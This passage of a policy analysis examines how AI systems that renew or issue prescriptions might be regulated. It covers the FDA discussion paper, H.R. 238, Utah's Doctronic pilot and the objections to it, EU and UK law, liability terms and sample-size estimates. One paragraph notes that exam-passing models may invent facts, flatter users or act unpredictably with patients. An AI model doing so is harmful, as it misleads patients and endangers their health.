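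In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither guidance nor a policy change. It proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. For instance, prescribing antibiotics for strep throat without a doctor may carry a different risk from starting a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke, as MedTech Dive reported. Software may also be riskier when patients use it directly, because they are less able to recognize a mistake (Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)).

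Under the proposal, a company would first test its finished product on standard cases covering skills such as recognizing emergencies, gathering information and adjusting doses for weak kidneys. It would then confirm the results under realistic conditions, using methods that range from old patient data to a randomized trial, though not every product would need a trial. As the law firm Covington pointed out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would require.

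The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues for this trade because studies before launch test one version on one group of patients, while monitoring continues as the product changes. Innolitics sells help with FDA applications and would like the early studies to be cheaper, but it makes a good point. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will agree, because the agency has been reluctant to make this trade with other devices.

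For prescriptions, the trade makes sense only with active monitoring for harm. Comments on the paper closed on October 19, and no later FDA rule or decision on autonomous prescribing is known as of early December.

### A federal bill and a medical license

Congress could settle part of the legal question. Under U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), also known as H.R. 238, an AI could qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs if the state authorized it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized it. The AI would need both permissions, so a Utah waiver alone wouldn't be enough. (LaRocco and colleagues describe the bill as requiring one or the other, which would be a much lower bar.)

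The bill doesn't set its own standard of evidence. PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* lists the FDA pathways that would count, and they require very different evidence. They include full premarket approval, which normally involves clinical trials, and the 510(k) pathway, which UpDoc passed without a clinical study. Emergency use authorization also counts, and the FDA can grant it when a product may be effective, without proof that it is. The bill has been with a House committee since January 2025, with no known progress, and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

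Bressman prefers a license modeled on medical training. A national body would define the skills an AI needs, test for them before deployment and keep checking afterward. He doesn't think a medical exam would be enough, because models that answer exam questions well may still invent facts, flatter the user or behave unpredictably with real patients. Part of this idea also appears in the FDA's announcement of the discussion paper, which describes tests inspired by how physicians are trained and evaluated.

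Medical training is a good guide to what to test, but a license for an AI would have to account for how it differs from a doctor. An AI that never asks about supplements endangers everyone who uses it, not just one doctor's patients. A software update can also change an AI overnight, so the license would have to apply to a particular version and limit what the company could change without a new test.

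### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European law is less open to an AI prescriber. The EU's main law on medicines, Directive 2001/83/EC, defines a prescription as one issued by "a professional person qualified to do so." Software that informs treatment decisions is a medical device under Regulation 2017/745. If those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm, the software is in the highest risk class, and its manufacturer must normally run a clinical investigation. An AI that renewed prescriptions for blood thinners would probably be in this class. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively.

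In the United Kingdom, the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 list the professionals who may prescribe, including doctors, dentists and some nurses and pharmacists. Software isn't on the list. The British medicines regulator runs a sandbox for AI medical devices, the AI Airlock, but taking part doesn't make a product a lawful prescriber.

| Route | Evidence it demands | Position in early December 2026 |
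|---|---|---|
| State waiver | Likely benefits and a plan to monitor risks | Utah has approved pilots that begin with doctors approving every prescription |
| FDA authorization | Anything from software and usability tests to a clinical trial | No known authorization of an autonomous prescriber |
| H.R. 238 | Whatever the state and the FDA each require | In committee |
| License modeled on medical training | Tests of defined skills before deployment, then regular checks | A proposal, with no national body to run it |
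| EU and UK law | Evidence for the device, plus a qualified human prescriber | No general route for an AI to be the prescriber |

### The licensing board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board learned about Doctronic's pilot only after it began. On April 20, 2026, eight doctors and three physician assistants on the board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In its letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that patients who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

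The state refused the next day, because a physician was still reviewing every decision. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing added that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that it included many of the safeguards they suggested. Doctronic's Matt Pavelle said the company was taking part in the process "as designed," according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*.

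Two national organizations have since sided with the board but want different things. In its June letter, the American College of Physicians (2026) opposed autonomous renewals "unless and until" there is clear, independently validated evidence that they are safe, effective and equitable. It wants studies, done in real clinics with representative patients, to measure whether the AI misses significant problems, wrongly approves or denies refills, or treats disadvantaged groups worse.

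Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, backed the suspension in May and proposed five principles:

- A licensed clinician who meaningfully reviews the patient's circumstances should be accountable for every prescription.
- Medical boards should require records of when clinicians override the AI.
- Patients should know that they are dealing with software and how much a physician reviews.
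- Companies should keep records that investigators can use.
- Medical boards should coordinate with federal regulators.

The first principle would rule out autonomous prescribing however good the evidence became. The college leaves room to change its position in response to evidence, although it also wants "appropriate physician oversight" to continue and doesn't specify how much.

Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute told the Associated Press that resistance to medical AI comes mainly from the economic fears of doctors and other health workers. Some of it probably does, but companies also have a financial interest in ending physician review. Knowing either side's motives doesn't help determine whether a patient needs a potassium test.

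### The comparison with ordinary care

Utah's best argument is that ordinary care often falls short of what critics demand from the AI. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) described doctors who approve refills from a queue with little review of recent tests, and telehealth clinicians who renew medicines for patients whose records they usually can't see. A Utah pharmacist may also dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorization, limited to a 30-day supply or the quantity last dispensed, if the drug isn't a controlled substance.

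The office then conceded that emergency doctors can examine the patient, and that a pharmacist talks to the patient in person and may remember earlier prescriptions. Doctronic's AI can do neither. The office also acknowledged that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. It called the comparison "not a complete defense of the Doctronic model," but still used it later in the memorandum as a reason not to require health records.

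An emergency refill is meant to keep the patient supplied until the prescriber can decide, whereas an AI renewal replaces that decision and may do so several times a year.

Telehealth and queued refills are closer comparisons, but they show that limited review is common without showing that it is safe. The office wrote that there is little national data on how thoroughly clinicians review renewals, so nobody knows how much harm current practice causes, which is the level the AI would have to match.

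It would be unfair to require an AI to be safer than good ordinary care, but requiring more proof of safety from an AI than from a doctor is easier to defend. Regulators have decades of malpractice claims, complaints and research showing how doctors fail, but very little experience of how an AI renewal service fails. The AI's mistakes may also affect many more patients before anyone notices.

Even if the AI only has to match clinicians, the standard depends on which clinicians are chosen. In its discussion paper, the FDA suggested either the consensus of a qualified panel or a median clinician in practice. Suppose 1,000 patients request renewals. A panel would require a test before renewing for 60 of them, while a typical busy doctor would require one for 20. An AI that required tests for 30, all among the panel's 60, would look more careful than the doctor but would miss half of the patients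 the panel wanted to test. For drugs like rivaroxaban, the panel is the better comparator, because the typical doctor may be missing the same patients as the AI.

### How many deaths could easier renewals prevent?

The office also wants any safety analysis to count the harm from missed medicines, which it put at around 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. If easier renewals prevented even a small share of those deaths, that could outweigh many mistakes by the AI.

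The office took the figure from *Adherence and health care costs*, a 2014 review by Iuga and McGuire. But the figure was already circulating in the 1990s, when the country had about 80 million fewer people and many of today's medicines didn't exist. Since it hasn't changed in 30 years, it is probably a rough guess that people have kept repeating.

It is also hard to know how many of those people died because they missed their medicine. Simpson and colleagues pooled 21 studies in *A meta-analysis of the association between adherence to drug therapy and mortality* (2006). People who reliably took beneficial drugs had 45% lower odds of dying than those who didn't, but people who reliably took a placebo likewise had 44% lower odds. The placebo can't have saved them, so people who take their tablets reliably must differ in other ways, such as being healthier to begin with.

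Trials that remove a barrier give a better idea of what easier access can do. In *Full Coverage for Preventive Medications after Myocardial Infarction* (2011), Choudhry and colleagues studied 5,855 heart attack patients. Adherence was 4 to 6 percentage points higher among those whose insurance covered the full cost of their preventive drugs. The rate of the trial's main outcome, a first major vascular event or a procedure to restore blood flow, didn't fall significantly, though some secondary outcomes improved. Easier renewal removes a different barrier, but these results suggest that its benefit could be real and still much smaller than the total harm from missed medicines.

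A rough calculation for Utah, accepting the 125,000 figure, might go like this:

1. Utah has about 1% of the US population, so its share would be 1,250 deaths a year.
2. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting the prescription. If the same share applies to deaths, that leaves 375.
3. If 10% of those patients used the AI service, and it prevented half of the deaths among them, it would save about 19 lives a year.

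The last step is a guess, and the first two use weak figures. Even if the estimate of 19 lives is right, most of them don't depend on ending physician review, because patients could use the same service with a doctor approving each renewal. If the wait for approval made 1 in 20 of those patients give up, ending the review would save about one more life a year. In a service that issued 50,000 renewals a year, one extra death a year from an unreviewed mistake would cancel that benefit.

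Doctronic could reply that physician review makes a cheap service impossible. At $120 an hour, three minutes of a doctor's time costs $6, more than the $4 Doctronic charges for a renewal. If review pushed the price to $10, some patients might go without their medicine. This is a serious argument, and the pilot could test it by recording how many patients drop out at different prices and waiting times. That data would be much more useful to the state than the 125,000 figure.

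### Liability for a wrong renewal

Doctors who carelessly harm patients can face malpractice claims. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied that its service created a doctor–patient relationship. The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Treating a brain bleed costs far more than $200, and at $4 a renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap.

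In its memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice waiver, lifting the damages cap, and removing the denial of a doctor–patient relationship for renewals in the pilot. These changes follow from the office's own comparison with ordinary care, because a company that wants regulators to judge its AI by the standard of ordinary care should also accept ordinary liability.

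According to Nonalgorithmic, the state's November draft legislation would hold the company responsible as a provider and would not shield it from malpractice claims. That would help protect the physicians whose names appear on the prescriptions. LaRocco and colleagues described bad outcomes to clinicians in a survey and asked who was responsible. The clinicians assigned more responsibility to organizations than to individuals, but accepted more responsibility themselves when the AI had passed the case to a doctor for review.

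Liability can't replace evidence gathered beforehand. A patient who stops taking a tablet because of side effects will probably never sue, and one who has a stroke may not connect it to a prescription renewal. Liability may also give a company another reason not to look for harm, since every case it finds could become a claim.

### Matching the evidence to the risk

The amount of evidence should depend mainly on what happens when the AI is wrong. Let h be the chance that a wrong approval seriously harms the patient, and t the highest rate of serious harm that the state will tolerate across all approvals. The share of approvals that are wrong can then be no higher than

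t ÷ h

By the rule of three, the number of reviewed approvals needed, with no wrong ones among them, is about

n ≈ 3 × h ÷ t

Suppose the state tolerates 1 serious harm per 10,000 approvals. If a wrong renewal of a hay fever tablet seriously harms 1 patient in 1,000, the formula gives 30 cases. If a wrong renewal of a blood thinner harms 1 in 20, it gives 1,500.

Nobody should let an AI prescribe without physician review after only 30 cases, because patients deserve the right medicine even when the wrong one is harmless. For blood thinners, 1,500 cases are enough only if the reviewers recognize every wrong approval, which they can't do when the blood test needed to judge it is missing. The state therefore also needs data on what happened to the patients who took blood thinners.

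The table's middle column lists existing rules and proposals. The last column is a judgment about what the risks justify, and no regulator has adopted it.

| Type of prescription | Existing rules and proposals | Further evidence needed before ending review |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk renewals, such as hay fever tablets | Utah's phased review for Doctronic, with no pass mark | Tests on difficult written cases, a blind audit of a random sample, and follow-up of patients. No randomized trial |
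| Renewals needing laboratory checks, such as rivaroxaban | The same phases. Utah has proposed requiring current results for some drugs | A fixed rule against renewing without a recent result, an audit using full health records, and a large randomized trial that counts serious harm |
| Initial prescriptions | For Nolla's acne pilot, at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops | A comparison with clinicians who examine the same patients without seeing the AI's diagnosis, then a randomized trial against usual care |
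| Dose changes | Utah bars Doctronic from making them. The FDA has cleared software that adjusts insulin within a clinician's plan | Measurements before and after each change, a maximum dose that a clinician sets, and a randomized trial of disease control and harm |

Whether a prescription is initial or a renewal isn't a perfect guide to its risk. Nolla's service, described in Bruce (2026), *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, has to make a diagnosis, but the creams and gels it prescribes are much less dangerous than a blood thinner such as rivaroxaban. An initial prescription for mild acne could reasonably need less evidence than a rivaroxaban renewal.

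An acne trial would also be much smaller, because improvement is common and easy to see. If 40% of patients improve under usual care and the margin is 10 percentage points, a non-inferiority trial would need about 380 patients per arm, compared with 3,070 in the renewal trial. A trial of that size could miss rare mistakes, such as treating a skin cancer as acne, so the company would need to test for those separately with photographs of known cases.

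Dose changes for blood pressure drugs are similar, because a home monitor shows within weeks whether the new dose is working. If patients' readings have a standard deviation of 15 points, about 390 patients per arm would be enough to test whether the AI controls blood pressure to within 3 points of what doctors achieve. Too high a dose can also cause fainting, falls and kidney injury, but these are rare enough that ruling out an increase would still take thousands of patients.
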